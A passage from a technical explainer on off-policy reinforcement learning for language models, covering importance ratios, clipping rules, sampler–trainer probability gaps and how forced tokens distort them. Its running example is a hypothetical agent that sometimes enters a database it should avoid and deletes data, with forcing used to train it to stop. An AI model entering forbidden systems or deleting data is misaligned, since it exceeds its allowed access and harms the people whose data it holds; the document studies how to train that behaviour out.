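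GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) takes the geometric mean of a rollout's ratios instead of their product, so the correction is no longer exact, as Zhang and colleagues note. If a rollout has 100 tokens, and one forced "enter" has a ratio of 0.001 while the others have a ratio of 1, the weight is $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.93$, which is still close to 1.

### How variance grows with forcing

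Products of ratios become erratic as the number of altered decisions grows. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the case where the ratios are independent:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\prod_{j \le t} r_j\Big) = \prod_{j \le t} \big(1 + \chi_j^2\big) - 1.$$

Here $\chi_j^2$ is the variance of the ratio at step $j$, and it measures how much the policy and the behaviour distribution differ there. It is about 1 for the half-forced entry.

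Suppose that the agent faces ten such decisions and that the developer flips a coin at each one to decide whether to force the rare option. The variance of the weight is then about 1,000, and with twenty decisions it is about a million. With ten decisions, roughly one rollout in a thousand contains none of the rare options and has a weight of 1,024, while 99% of rollouts have a weight of about 0.001 or less. The average weight is still 1, but most batches of a few hundred rollouts would contain almost no rollouts with a substantial weight.

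This doubling at each step matches a general result in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017), which proves that the error of the per-decision estimator can grow as $2^H$ with the number of decisions $H$. Even after dividing by the sum of the weights, reducing the error by a constant can still take on the order of $2^H$ rollouts. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, as rollouts get longer, the estimate based on full products converges to zero almost surely, even though it is unbiased. It also finds conditions under which the per-decision estimator's variance grows only polynomially. A language model that receives a single reward at the end gains little from the per-decision form, because that reward comes after all the tokens.

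Small differences also add up. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives an exact formula for the variance of the weight when two policies choose between two actions with swapped probabilities. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 3.7 after ten decisions and about five million after a hundred. Raising the temperature has a similar effect. At $T = 2$, the database agent's entry decision has a $\chi^2$ of only 0.03, but 500 tokens with the same value would give a variance of about two million. A developer who wants usable weights should raise the temperature for only a few tokens.

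Only the altered decisions affect the weight, however. Guo and colleagues show that a step drops out of the product when the two policies agree on it, so if only three steps of a long episode differ, the effective horizon is three. After a forced "enter", the agent can write 500 tokens of its own without adding any variance to the weight.

Long inserted texts have a different problem, because the forced rollouts get almost no weight. If one coin flip decides whether a rollout starts with a fixed text, the weight takes only a few values and its variance stays low. But even if the policy would give each of 500 inserted tokens a probability of 0.9, the product is about $10^{-23}$. Peng and colleagues trained on 500-word prefixes written by another model, and with exact weights those rollouts would have had almost no effect.

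A weight this small is correct for that exact wording, but the developer probably cares about every text with the same effect. In the earlier example of a twenty-token request for access, one token had a probability of 0.001 and the others 0.9 each. Forcing the whole call gives a weight of 0.000135, because the policy would use this wording in only 13.5% of the cases where it requests access. Forcing only the decisive token and letting the policy write the rest raises the weight to 0.001 and covers the other wordings too.

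### Correcting the action but not the history

PPO and GRPO avoid long products by weighting each token only by its own ratio. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on rollouts from slightly older versions of the policy and shows that token ratios give the exact gradient of a substitute objective. In that objective, the current policy chooses the action at each step, but the situations in which it chooses and the values of what follows still come from the behaviour distribution.

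In the database example, the entry decision comes first, so it has no earlier history to correct and its own ratio is enough. "Stop" has a ratio of 1 because the current policy sampled it, and that ratio doesn't reflect how rarely the agent would be in the database without forcing. With half of the rollouts forced, the treatments compare as follows.

| Treatment | Gradient for "enter" | Gradient for "stop" |
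|---|---|---|
| Forced token left in at full weight | −0.21 | 0.053 |
| Forced token masked, separate baselines | −0.00042 | 0.053 |
| Each token weighted by its own ratio | −0.00085 | 0.053 |
| Own ratio times prefix ratio | −0.00085 | 0.000105 |
| Ordinary sampling | −0.00085 | 0.000105 |

Weighting each token by its own ratio penalizes entry correctly but still amplifies practice in stopping by a factor of 500. Because of this extra practice, the method does not recover the ordinary objective, though a developer might prefer it for the same reason. It requires a correct value of $b$ for the forced token.

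Hu and colleagues also bound the difference between the substitute objective and the true one:

$$|J(\pi) - \mathcal{L}_b(\pi)| \le 2 A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the substitute objective, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the largest difference at step $t$ between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. The error is small if the policies differ very little over the whole rollout, as in ordinary training. A single half-forced entry has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which alone makes the bound half of $A_{\max}$.

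The bound also applies only to the objective's value, not its gradient. In the half-forced example, the substitute objective equals the true expected return, 0.99915, but its gradient for "stop" is 500 times too large. A small error in the value therefore doesn't guarantee that the update is right.

Some evidence suggests that including the prefix ratio helps in ordinary training. CTPO multiplies the ratios up to each token and lets the permitted range of the product widen with position. Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, trained models to solve competition problems with the help of Python code. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.2% with GRPO, 47.7% with GSPO and 51.4% with CTPO. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6%, 55.5% and 58.8%. But with a fixed range, the larger model reached only 55.7% with CTPO, so most of its gain over GRPO came from the wider range and not from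 the prefix ratio. The proof also doesn't strictly apply to CTPO, which uses the final reward as the advantage. None of these runs contained forced text, and a prefix ratio of 0.001 is far from the values that ordinary training produces.

### What made stale training collapse

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that neglecting the prefix ratio can do harm. Generating rollouts in a few large batches is faster than switching constantly between generation and training, but the policy then learns from text generated by older versions of itself. Tian and colleagues took 1,024 updates before generating new rollouts, while GRPO typically takes about four.

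Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in this way was stable with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but levelled off early because clipping removed more and more tokens. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio of tokens in low-scoring rollouts fell sharply, meaning that the policy had become much less likely to produce those tokens than the older version that generated them.

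To find the harmful updates, Tian and colleagues marked every token with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. They then removed different parts of the rollouts that contained such a token. The last two columns show the share of all tokens removed and the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, both from complete runs of 4,096 updates.

| Removed from low-scoring rollouts | Outcome | Tokens removed | Accuracy |
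|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse | – | – |
| Only the marked tokens | Collapse | – | – |
| Everything after the first marked token | Stable | 3.5% | 47.6% |
| Everything after it except further marked tokens | Stable | 3.1% | 47.9% |
| The whole rollout | Stable | 4.0% | 48.0% |

Removing the marked tokens made no difference because their tiny ratios had already reduced their gradients to almost zero. The tokens after them caused the damage. If a marked token has a ratio of 0.0001 and a later token has a ratio of 0.5, GRPO gives the later token a weight of 0.5 instead of the product of the two ratios, 0.00005. It therefore gives 10,000 times too much weight to what the model does in a situation it now rarely reaches.

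Tian and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem that compares how often each position occurs in the stored data with how often it would occur if the current policy had written the prefix. The divergence between the two can be arbitrarily large even when every retained token has an unremarkable ratio of its own. The evidence that this mismatch causes collapse comes from the ablation, not the theorem. They didn't try weighting the later tokens by the prefix ratio, so it's unclear whether a true correction would have worked as well as removal.

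Hu and colleagues found something similar with less stale data. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, they dropped either single tokens whose probability had drifted too far or whole rollouts whose average drift was too large. Training was stable for 2,160 updates when they dropped whole rollouts, but collapsed by update 1,237 when they dropped single tokens, with accuracy on AMC23, a mathematics competition, falling from a peak of 51.9% to 26.3%. They attribute the collapse to dropped tokens remaining in the context of all later tokens. That may not be the full reason, because another 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for nearly 5,900 updates with no filter and didn't collapse, although its accuracy stopped improving.

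### Does this condemn masked forcing?

Masking a forced "enter" and training on what follows looks much like the setup in the second row of the table, which collapsed. In both cases the code removes an improbable token from the loss and trains at full weight on the text after it. But the current policy has just written the text after a forced "enter", whereas in the stale runs an older policy wrote it up to about a thousand updates earlier.

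When the continuation is freshly sampled, deletions appear in the batch only as often as the agent still deletes data. As the agent learns to stop and its chance of stopping rises from 0.3 to 0.95, the gradient for "stop" falls from 0.105 to 0.024. The masked update also needs no prefix ratio, because its objective starts in the forced state.

If the continuation were a single stale token, its own ratio would correct it completely. An old batch with 70% deletions would give the same 0.024 with "stop" weighted by 0.95/0.3 and "delete" by 0.05/0.7. But a real continuation has hundreds of tokens, and a token's own ratio doesn't correct for the stale tokens before it. If 100 stale tokens each have a ratio of 0.95, the uncorrected factor at the next token is the product of those ratios, about 0.006. The final reward also depends on how the old policy finished the rollout, and the current policy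 might finish it differently.

The ablation therefore doesn't show that training on tokens that follow an improbable prefix is harmful in itself, because the improbable prefix and the stale continuation always occurred together in those runs, and removing the later tokens removed both. Earlier experiments with masked prefixes also give reason to doubt that it is harmful. The 500-word prefixes of Peng and colleagues must have been far less probable than one in 10,000, and the training still improved the model. But most such runs lasted only hundreds of updates, and the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw took more than a thousand.

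Fresh continuations still carry risks. Updates on text after a forced prefix can change ordinary behaviour through shared weights. There may also be many more of these updates, since a developer might force half of all rollouts, whereas Tian and colleagues removed at most about 4% of tokens on average. Continuations can also become stale if the training code reuses them for many updates or if rollouts wait in a queue. The agent would then learn from old text after an improbable prefix, which is close to the condition in which training collapsed.

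Tian and colleagues didn't test fresh continuations. A direct test would repeat their run that collapsed, but cut each low-scoring rollout after its first marked token and sample the rest from the current policy before each update. If the prefixes were masked and each had its own group baseline, the run would keep the original's improbable prefixes but have no stale text in the loss. If it also collapsed, masked forcing would be much riskier than its derivation suggests.

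## Why do the sampler and the trainer report different probabilities, and how does forcing add to it?

Computing an importance ratio requires the probability that each token had when it entered the text. Two programs compute token probabilities during training. The sampler, often vLLM or SGLang, computes them while generating the rollouts, and the trainer, often FSDP or Megatron, computes them again and updates the weights. Even with the same weights and text, their results usually differ slightly and occasionally differ completely. Forced tokens add a separate error because the sampler never chose them, so their recorded probabilities may be unrelated to how they entered the text.

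### Rounding, kernels and experts

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch*, Wang (2026) identifies this as the root cause of the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, especially with BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But if the two small numbers are added first, their sum is 0.006, and 1 + 0.006 rounds to 1.0078. Kernels, the GPU programs that carry out single operations such as matrix multiplication, usually keep their running sums in a more precise format, but they still round the results, and the differences pass through dozens of layers.

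The sampler and the trainer add numbers in different orders for several reasons. The trainer processes the whole text at once, while the sampler generates one token at a time and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. They split the model across GPUs differently, and the sampler uses fast kernels that the trainer can't use. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) notes that even a deterministic kernel can give different results for the same text, because the number of other requests in the batch affects how the kernel divides up the sum.

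Mixture-of-experts models make small differences larger. Their router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the sampler and trainer then compute the token's probability with different weights.

Logit errors change the log-probabilities of improbable tokens the most. If a token has probability $p$, an error of $\varepsilon$ in its logit changes its log-probability by about $(1-p)\,\varepsilon$. An error of 0.1 causes a relative change of about 0.01% in the probability of "stay out" (0.999) and about 10% in the probability of "enter" (0.001). Forcing adds many improbable tokens to the batch, so it raises the average gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities even if the engines are no less accurate than before.

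### What the gap does to training

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem with a 32-billion-parameter model. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0, although both had the same weights. Most differences are much smaller. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* measures the gap as

$$\delta_t = \log \pi^{\text{trainer}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi^{\text{sampler}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

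In training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average size of $\delta_t$ was small, but the largest value in a batch could be close to 1, meaning one probability was about 2.7 times the other. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the most likely continuation of "The problem states" was "that" in the sampler, but a colon and a line break in the trainer, with a probability of 0.56.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) began looking into the gap after their training runs failed. They used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model to solve problems with tools, and in all four runs the gradients suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so stale data couldn't be the cause there, and they suspected the difference between the engines. But they had no run without that difference to compare against, so they had only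 inferred the cause by elimination.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* compares training with vLLM to training with VeXact, a sampler that uses the same model code and kernels as the trainer and fixes the order of every sum, so that sampler and trainer compute identical probabilities. With REINFORCE and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run went well until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Because only the sampler differed, this is strong evidence that the numerical gap can cause collapse by itself, at least on mathematics, the only domain tested.

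The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave similar results with GRPO. With VeXact, the training reward stayed near 0.93. With vLLM, when the trainer recomputed the old policy's probabilities (the denominators of the ratios), the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. When these probabilities came directly from the sampler, the reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further.

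If the trainer recomputes the denominators, the ratios compare the trainer with itself and don't show its gap from the sampler. Estimates of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The sampler's probabilities are the right denominators, but the update still raises or lowers the trainer's probabilities. In a separate test over the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

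Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) find in *Beyond Precision* that the gap and the gradient noise grow together during training, and they propose a schedule for lowering the learning rate. This is compatible with the VeXact result, because the engines' arithmetic creates the gap and training may determine how large it becomes.

### Repairs at the source

The simplest fix is a more precise number format. FP16 uses 16 bits, like BF16, but devotes more of them to precision, and in FP16 the earlier sum gives about 1.0059 in either order. It covers a smaller range, so training code has to multiply the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from vanishing, then divide the gradients by the same factor. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites two groups that found training more stable with FP16 than with BF16. According to Wang, running the sampler in 32-bit precision also makes training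 more stable but takes about twice as long. Kernels with a fixed order of addition can make the sampler's and trainer's probabilities match exactly, but they are also considerably slower.

For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can reuse the sampler's choice of experts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, calls this Keep Routing. DeepSeek has used it since the earlier V3-0324 and describes it as crucial for stable training, but the report doesn't compare training with and without it. When a developer replays a stored prefix, the trainer must use the routes from the current sampler's pass over that prefix. The routes from the original rollout may come from older weights and didn't affect the new continuation.

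Many developers leave the gap in place and correct for it afterwards by capping large ratios or dropping rollouts with a large total gap. These corrections need a meaningful sampler probability for every token, and a forced token may not have one.

### Three records of one forced token

Suppose a developer inserts "enter" at the start of every rollout. The training data could contain any of three behaviour probabilities for it.

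| Recorded probability | Importance ratio | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, because the developer always inserts it | 0.001 | One fixed text opens every rollout |
| 0.001, the policy's own | 1 | The policy sampled the token itself |
| 0.2, from another model that wrote the opening | 0.005 | That model opens every rollout, and the developer keeps whatever it writes |

Recording the policy's own probability for a forced token is the most dangerous option, because the resulting ratio of 1 makes the token look like an ordinary sample. Any later correction that compares the trainer's probability with the recorded one will show no mismatch. If half of a group's rollouts are forced and the forced token is in the loss, capping the ratios then cannot reduce the oversized gradient on that token.

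Training code can accidentally record a probability of 1 for an inserted token. The code stores log-probabilities, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so filling missing entries with zeros gives every inserted token a probability of 1, even when the developer forces only half of the rollouts.

Selection changes the correct probability for another model's text, as it does for replayed tokens. If that model enters the database in 20% of its openings and the developer discards the rest, every remaining rollout enters the database. The correct probability of entering is therefore 0.2/0.2 = 1, but the log still contains 0.2.

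The recorded probability of a forced token can still affect training after the token is masked from the loss. Some methods multiply the ratios of all tokens into one weight for the rollout. A masked "enter" with a ratio of 0.001 would then shrink that weight a thousandfold and cancel the extra practice in stopping. The code therefore has to leave the forced token out of this product as well as the loss.

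### What engines and frameworks store

vLLM treats prefilled text as part of the prompt, so it doesn't sample those tokens and returns their log-probabilities only on request. According to vLLM's user guide, such a request makes the engine ignore its cache and process the full prompt again. For "enter", this gives the policy's own probability of 0.001.

A developer can also force the token during sampling by requesting a single token and allowing only "enter". vLLM then counts the token as sampled, and the log-probability it reports depends on one setting. By default, vLLM calculates log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before it applies any list of allowed tokens, so "enter" has a probability of 0.001. In `processed_logprobs` mode, vLLM calculates them after all adjustments, so "enter" has a probability of 1.

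In the open-source training framework verl, the documented output for an agent's rollout has a mask but no entry for a token's behaviour probability. Swift, another open-source framework, checks for rollouts that have drifted too far from the policy. The check uses the sampler's log-probabilities if they are available, and otherwise the old policy's recomputed ones. With the recomputed ones, a forced "enter" has a ratio of 1 at the first update, so the check can't detect the forcing or the gap between the engines.

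Miles, a framework for training agents, keeps one growing record per rollout of token IDs, sampler log-probabilities and chosen experts. The model GLM-4.7 ends its turn by generating the token that opens the next message, and sometimes that token opens the wrong kind of message. Miles then forces the correct token in its place and sets its loss mask to zero, as LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes. If a developer wants to reweight a forced token instead of masking it, the code that inserts the token should also store $b$, because only that code contains the insertion rule.

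### Temperature

Every token still has an exact behaviour probability when the temperature is raised, but the engine may not report it. If one of two possible tokens has a probability of 0.01, its odds are 1 to 99. Sampling at a temperature of 2 changes the odds to their square root, about 1 to 9.95, so the sampler draws the token with probability 0.091. The correct importance ratio is 0.01/0.091, or 0.11.

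By default, vLLM computes the reported log-probability before it applies the temperature. It therefore reports 0.01, so the ratio comes out as 1 and the token counts nine times too often. The engine's previous version reported log-probabilities after temperature, according to comments in the source code, so training code written for that version can lose its correction after an upgrade without any error. When Yao and colleagues wrote in August 2025, the newer engine could not return the adjusted values, so they had to patch it. The `processed_logprobs` mode now returns them.

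The trainer can make the opposite mistake if it divides its logits by the temperature. The last column of this table shows how often the sampler draws the token, multiplied by the token's ratio. This product should be 0.01 for the original policy.

| Trainer's probability | Sampler's report | Ratio | Weighted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, without temperature | 0.091, after temperature | 0.11 | 0.01 |
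| 0.01, without temperature | 0.01, before temperature | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0.091, with temperature | 0.091, after temperature | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0.091, with temperature | 0.01, before temperature | 9.1 | 0.83 |

If both engines include the temperature, the update is exact, but for the model's policy at temperature 2. That is reasonable if the developer will also deploy the model at that temperature. The last combination is the worst, because a ratio of 9.1 multiplies an excess that is already ninefold. Developers who raise the temperature for only a few tokens need to store the temperature for each token, so that the trainer doesn't apply one value to the whole rollout.

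### Top-p sampling

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$, removes all others, and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to 1. The database agent's four options were running the usual script (0.80), reading the log (0.15), asking a colleague (0.049) and entering the database (0.001). With $p = 0.99$, the sampler keeps the first three, which add up to 0.999, so the agent never enters the database and ordinary training never reaches the danger state. If the deployed agent samples without top-p, it still enters the database once in a thousand tasks.

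Top-p also distorts the ratios of the tokens it keeps. With $p = 0.9$, it keeps only the script and the log, whose probabilities rise to 0.842 and 0.158. A trainer that computes probabilities over all four options gives each of them a ratio of 0.95, even though the weights haven't changed. Such ratios are never above 1, so they don't cancel out over a long rollout.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a method called Keep Sampling Mask, which stores the set of tokens the sampler could choose from at each position and applies the same restriction in the trainer. This mask limits the tokens over which the trainer computes probabilities, whereas a loss mask removes a token's term from the loss. Both engines then choose from the same options, and the ratio of their probabilities returns to 1. The report says that top-p sampling with the stored mask kept the model's language consistent during training,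 but it gives no figures. The method does not restore the excluded options, so the objective is still that of an agent that cannot choose them.

A mask from ordinary top-p sampling excludes a forced "enter", so the trainer gives it a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. If the developer instead stores a mask in which "enter" is the only option, the trainer gives it a probability of 1 whatever the weights are. The gradient of a constant is zero, so the token contributes no gradient, just as if it were masked in the loss.

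The order matters when a developer combines temperature and top-p, and vLLM applies temperature first. At temperature 2, the probability of "enter" among the four options rises to 0.021, so a top-p limit of 0.99 keeps it, although the same limit would have removed it at temperature 1. The processed mode then reports 0.021, which is the exact behaviour probability.

### Inserted text and token boundaries

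A developer usually writes or stores inserted text as characters, but the model reads tokens, and the same characters can be split into tokens in several ways. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of "HAVING", which a model might generate as "H" and "AVING" but a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might divide into "HAV" and "ING". In ordinary agent training, this change in tokens happens when code converts the model's output to text and back to tokens. NVIDIA's documentation lists it among the causes of mismatched log-probabilities.

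Forcing can also introduce unusual token splits. If an agent wrote "database" as a single token and the developer cuts the stored text after "data", the resulting prefix ends in the token "data". The policy then has to continue with "base", a split it would almost never produce itself. A space at the end of a handwritten prefix can cause the same problem, because many tokenisers attach the space to the following word. Masked training still computes the correct gradient for such a prefix, but the agent will not meet anything like it on its own.

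The error in importance weights can be very large. If the policy gives "database" a probability of 0.3 at that point and "data" 0.0001, the cut makes the prefix ratio 3,000 times too small. According to vLLM's article, weights on individual tokens can't correct a changed split. The sampler's and trainer's probabilities are for different token sequences, so the code has no matching pair to divide.

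Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends keeping the sampled token IDs and never re-tokenising decoded text. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return those IDs through its chat interface. A developer who replays a prefix should cut it between stored tokens. Handwritten text has no original tokens, so the developer should tokenise it once and give the result to both the sampler and the trainer. An automatic check may miss an unusual token split. For example, Miles compares its record with a fresh rendering of the conversation after each rollout, but it is designed to accept different tokens that decode to the same text.

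Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into the model's input, can remove forced text. LMSYS reports that the default templates of the reasoning models Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop the model's earlier reasoning whenever a new user message arrives, and some agent software delivers terminal output as user messages. Suppose a developer inserts unsafe reasoning and the agent decides two turns later whether to stop. By then, the template may have dropped the inserted reasoning from the sampler's context. If the trainer scores "stop" with the reasoning still present, it trains the model on a decision that the agent made without seeing that reasoning. Miles turns this pruning off. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last edit as a prompt and computing the loss only on what follows.

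### Forced tokens in the diagnostics

Developers monitor the gap between the engines with summary statistics, and forced tokens can distort all of them. Swift reports, among others, the mean importance weight, which should be 1, and the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]},$$

which is 1 when all weights $w$ are equal and falls as they become more uneven. Suppose the sampler and trainer agree perfectly, and each rollout's weight is the product of its ratios.

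| Forced rollouts | Recorded probability of "enter" | Mean weight | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.001, the policy's own | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.5005, the true value | 1 | 0.50 |
| All | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The effective sample size of 0.50 comes entirely from the forcing, though it could be mistaken for a serious numerical fault. In the last row, the effective sample size is perfect even though every weight is a thousandth of its normal value. In the first row, both statistics look normal because the record doesn't show the forcing.

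Long insertions distort averages over tokens even more. If a rollout has 500 inserted tokens, each with a probability of 0.5 under the policy but recorded as 1, and 500 sampled tokens on which the engines agree, the average log-probability gap is 0.35, far more than ordinary rounding error would produce. If the policy's own probability from the trainer is recorded instead, the inserted tokens contribute gaps of exactly zero, and the average shows only half of any real gap on the sampled tokens.

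Forced tokens should therefore stay out of both the sum and the count in these statistics. They are still useful for checking the engines separately. vLLM's log-probabilities for a prefilled prompt and the trainer's values for the same tokens are both meant to be the policy's own, so at the same temperature any difference between them comes from the software, not from the forcing. Since forced tokens are often improbable, this check also covers the tokens on which a small logit error has the largest effect.

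## What do truncation, clipping and rejection do to forced tokens?

Training code usually caps large importance ratios, removes the gradient of tokens whose ratios have moved too far from 1, or drops tokens and whole rollouts with unusual ratios. Developers built these rules for small accidental differences between the policy that generated the tokens and the policy being trained, such as those from rounding errors or a few updates on one batch. A forced "enter" with a recorded probability of 1 has a ratio of 0.001, much further from 1 than such differences usually produce. Some rules leave that small weight unchanged, some discard the agent's recovery along with the forced token, and some make entering more likely.

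Suppose that ten rollouts of 200 tokens each begin with a forced "enter", the code leaves this token in the loss, and the other 199 tokens have a ratio of 1. As before, three agents stop and have an advantage of +0.35, and seven delete data and have an advantage of −0.15. With raw ratios, the weights on "enter" still cancel, since 0.001 × (3 × 0.35 − 7 × 0.15) = 0.

### Where the small ratio appears

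Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, the usage guide for verl, describes two ways to compute ratios. In decoupled mode, the trainer recomputes the probabilities of the policy that generated the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the code forms two ratios:

$$c_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The correction ratio $c_t$ accounts for the gap between trainer and sampler, and $r_t$ accounts for the updates made since. Bypass mode skips the recomputation and uses the single ratio $\pi_\theta/b$, which equals $c_t r_t$.

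In decoupled mode, the forced token "enter" has a correction ratio of 0.001, but PPO clipping acts only on $r_t$. At the first update $r_t$ is 1, so clipping has no effect on the token. In bypass mode, the single ratio is 0.001 and clipping applies to it. In the formulas below, $r_t$ is whichever ratio the rule acts on.

### Capping large ratios

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces each ratio with

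$$w_t = \min(r_t, C),$$

where $C$ is often 2. Yao and colleagues proposed it as a repair for the gap between the engines. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, it keeps training stable even when the sampler runs in a coarser number format to save time.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps only large ratios. Forcing makes a token more frequent than it would be under the policy, so its ratio is small and the cap doesn't change it. For a forced "enter", min(0.001, 2) = 0.001. According to Li's guide, verl sets no lower limit on these weights.

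The cap can still affect the alternative to the forced token. If a developer forces "enter" in three quarters of the rollouts and records the true probabilities, "stay out" has a ratio of 4. A cap of 2 halves its weight, so the baseline no longer cancels out of the average gradient. With the batch mean of 0.36 as the baseline, the gradient for "enter" is −0.00053 instead of −0.00085.

Capping reduces the scatter between batches (variance) but introduces such an error in the average (bias). For the agent with ten coin-flip entry decisions, capping the weight of each whole rollout at 2 cuts the variance of the weights from about 1,000 to 0.014, but it also cuts their average from 1 to 0.012. Rollouts without any entry make up 99% of the agent's ordinary behaviour, but after capping they keep only 16% of the total weight. Nearly all the rest goes to rollouts with exactly one entry.

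Li's *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (2025) similarly explains that token weights vary less than rollout weights, but their bias can grow with the square of the rollout's length. It calls capped rollout weights unbiased, which is true only if no weight reaches the cap.

### PPO clipping

PPO's objective for a token is the smaller of two terms:

$$L_t = \min\big(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

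The clip function moves $r_t$ to the nearest value in the range $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$, where $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a ratio of 0.001, it returns 0.8.

After a recovery, the advantage is +0.35 and the two terms are 0.00035 and 0.28. The minimum is 0.00035, which still depends on the policy, so the gradient weakly pushes up the probability of "enter". After a deletion, the advantage is −0.15 and the terms are −0.00015 and −0.12. The minimum is −0.12, a constant, so its gradient is zero and clipping has removed the push to lower that probability.

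Over the ten rollouts, the weights on "enter" add up to 3 × 0.00035 = 0.00105 instead of zero. The average push per rollout is 0.000105, about an eighth the size of the true gradient and in the wrong direction.

This asymmetry makes sense for ordinary tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as a mask that removes a token if its advantage is positive and its ratio is above the range, or if its advantage is negative and its ratio is below the range. In both cases, earlier updates have normally moved the probability far enough in the desired direction. A forced token has a low ratio without any such update, so the rule treats it as if training had already reduced its probability.

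Recording the correct probabilities doesn't help. In the mixed group, where half of the rollouts are forced, the true ratio is 0.002 for "enter" and 2 for "stay out". Every forced rollout has a negative advantage, so clipping removes the gradient from "enter". Every free rollout stays out and has an advantage of +0.425, but its ratio of 2 is above the clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the gradient from "stay out" too. The group therefore gives no gradient for the entry decision.

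Inserted text can also have large ratios if another model wrote it and gave some of its words a lower probability than the policy does. A word with probability 0.01 under that model and 0.5 under the policy has a ratio of 50. TIS would cap this at 2. PPO removes the word's gradient after a good outcome but keeps the full weight of 50 after a bad one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, warn about the same gap in the clipping rule when the mismatch comes from numerical errors. In their example, the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the trainer gives it 0.001, and they put the ratio at about 900. By their definition, the ratio is 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011, which clipping does block when the advantage is negative. The gradient would explode only with the reverse error, where the sampler gives 0.001 and the trainer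 gives 0.9.

Clipping single tokens may also widen the gap between the engines. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that, in mixture-of-experts models, the gap grew faster when clipping was stronger. The gap showed no such growth under a method that clips whole responses. The paper calls this comparison indirect evidence.

### Capping the weight and keeping the gradient

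CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) limits the ratio but keeps every token in the update. Its gradient for one token is

$$\hat r_t\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \hat r_t = \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}).$$

The code treats $\hat r_t$ as a constant when it differentiates. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which introduced the method, attributes most of the poor learning in its early experiments to PPO-style clipping, and accepts a slight bias to keep gradients from all tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the limit changes the strength of a token's signal, whereas PPO's clip can remove the signal entirely.

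For a forced "enter", the result depends on the lower limit. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) sets this limit to zero, so the token keeps its weight of 0.001 after both good and bad outcomes, and the ten weights cancel as they do without any rule.

A lower limit of 0.8 would raise the weight from 0.001 to 0.8. The contributions within the all-forced group would still cancel, but in the mixed group the push on the entry logit would be about −0.17, or 200 times the true gradient. *DISPO* (2026) uses separate limits for correct and incorrect responses. If the lower limit were 0.8 for positive advantages and 0.5 for negative ones, even the all-forced group would push towards entering, with a total weight of 1.05 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.315.

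### Dropping tokens outside a band

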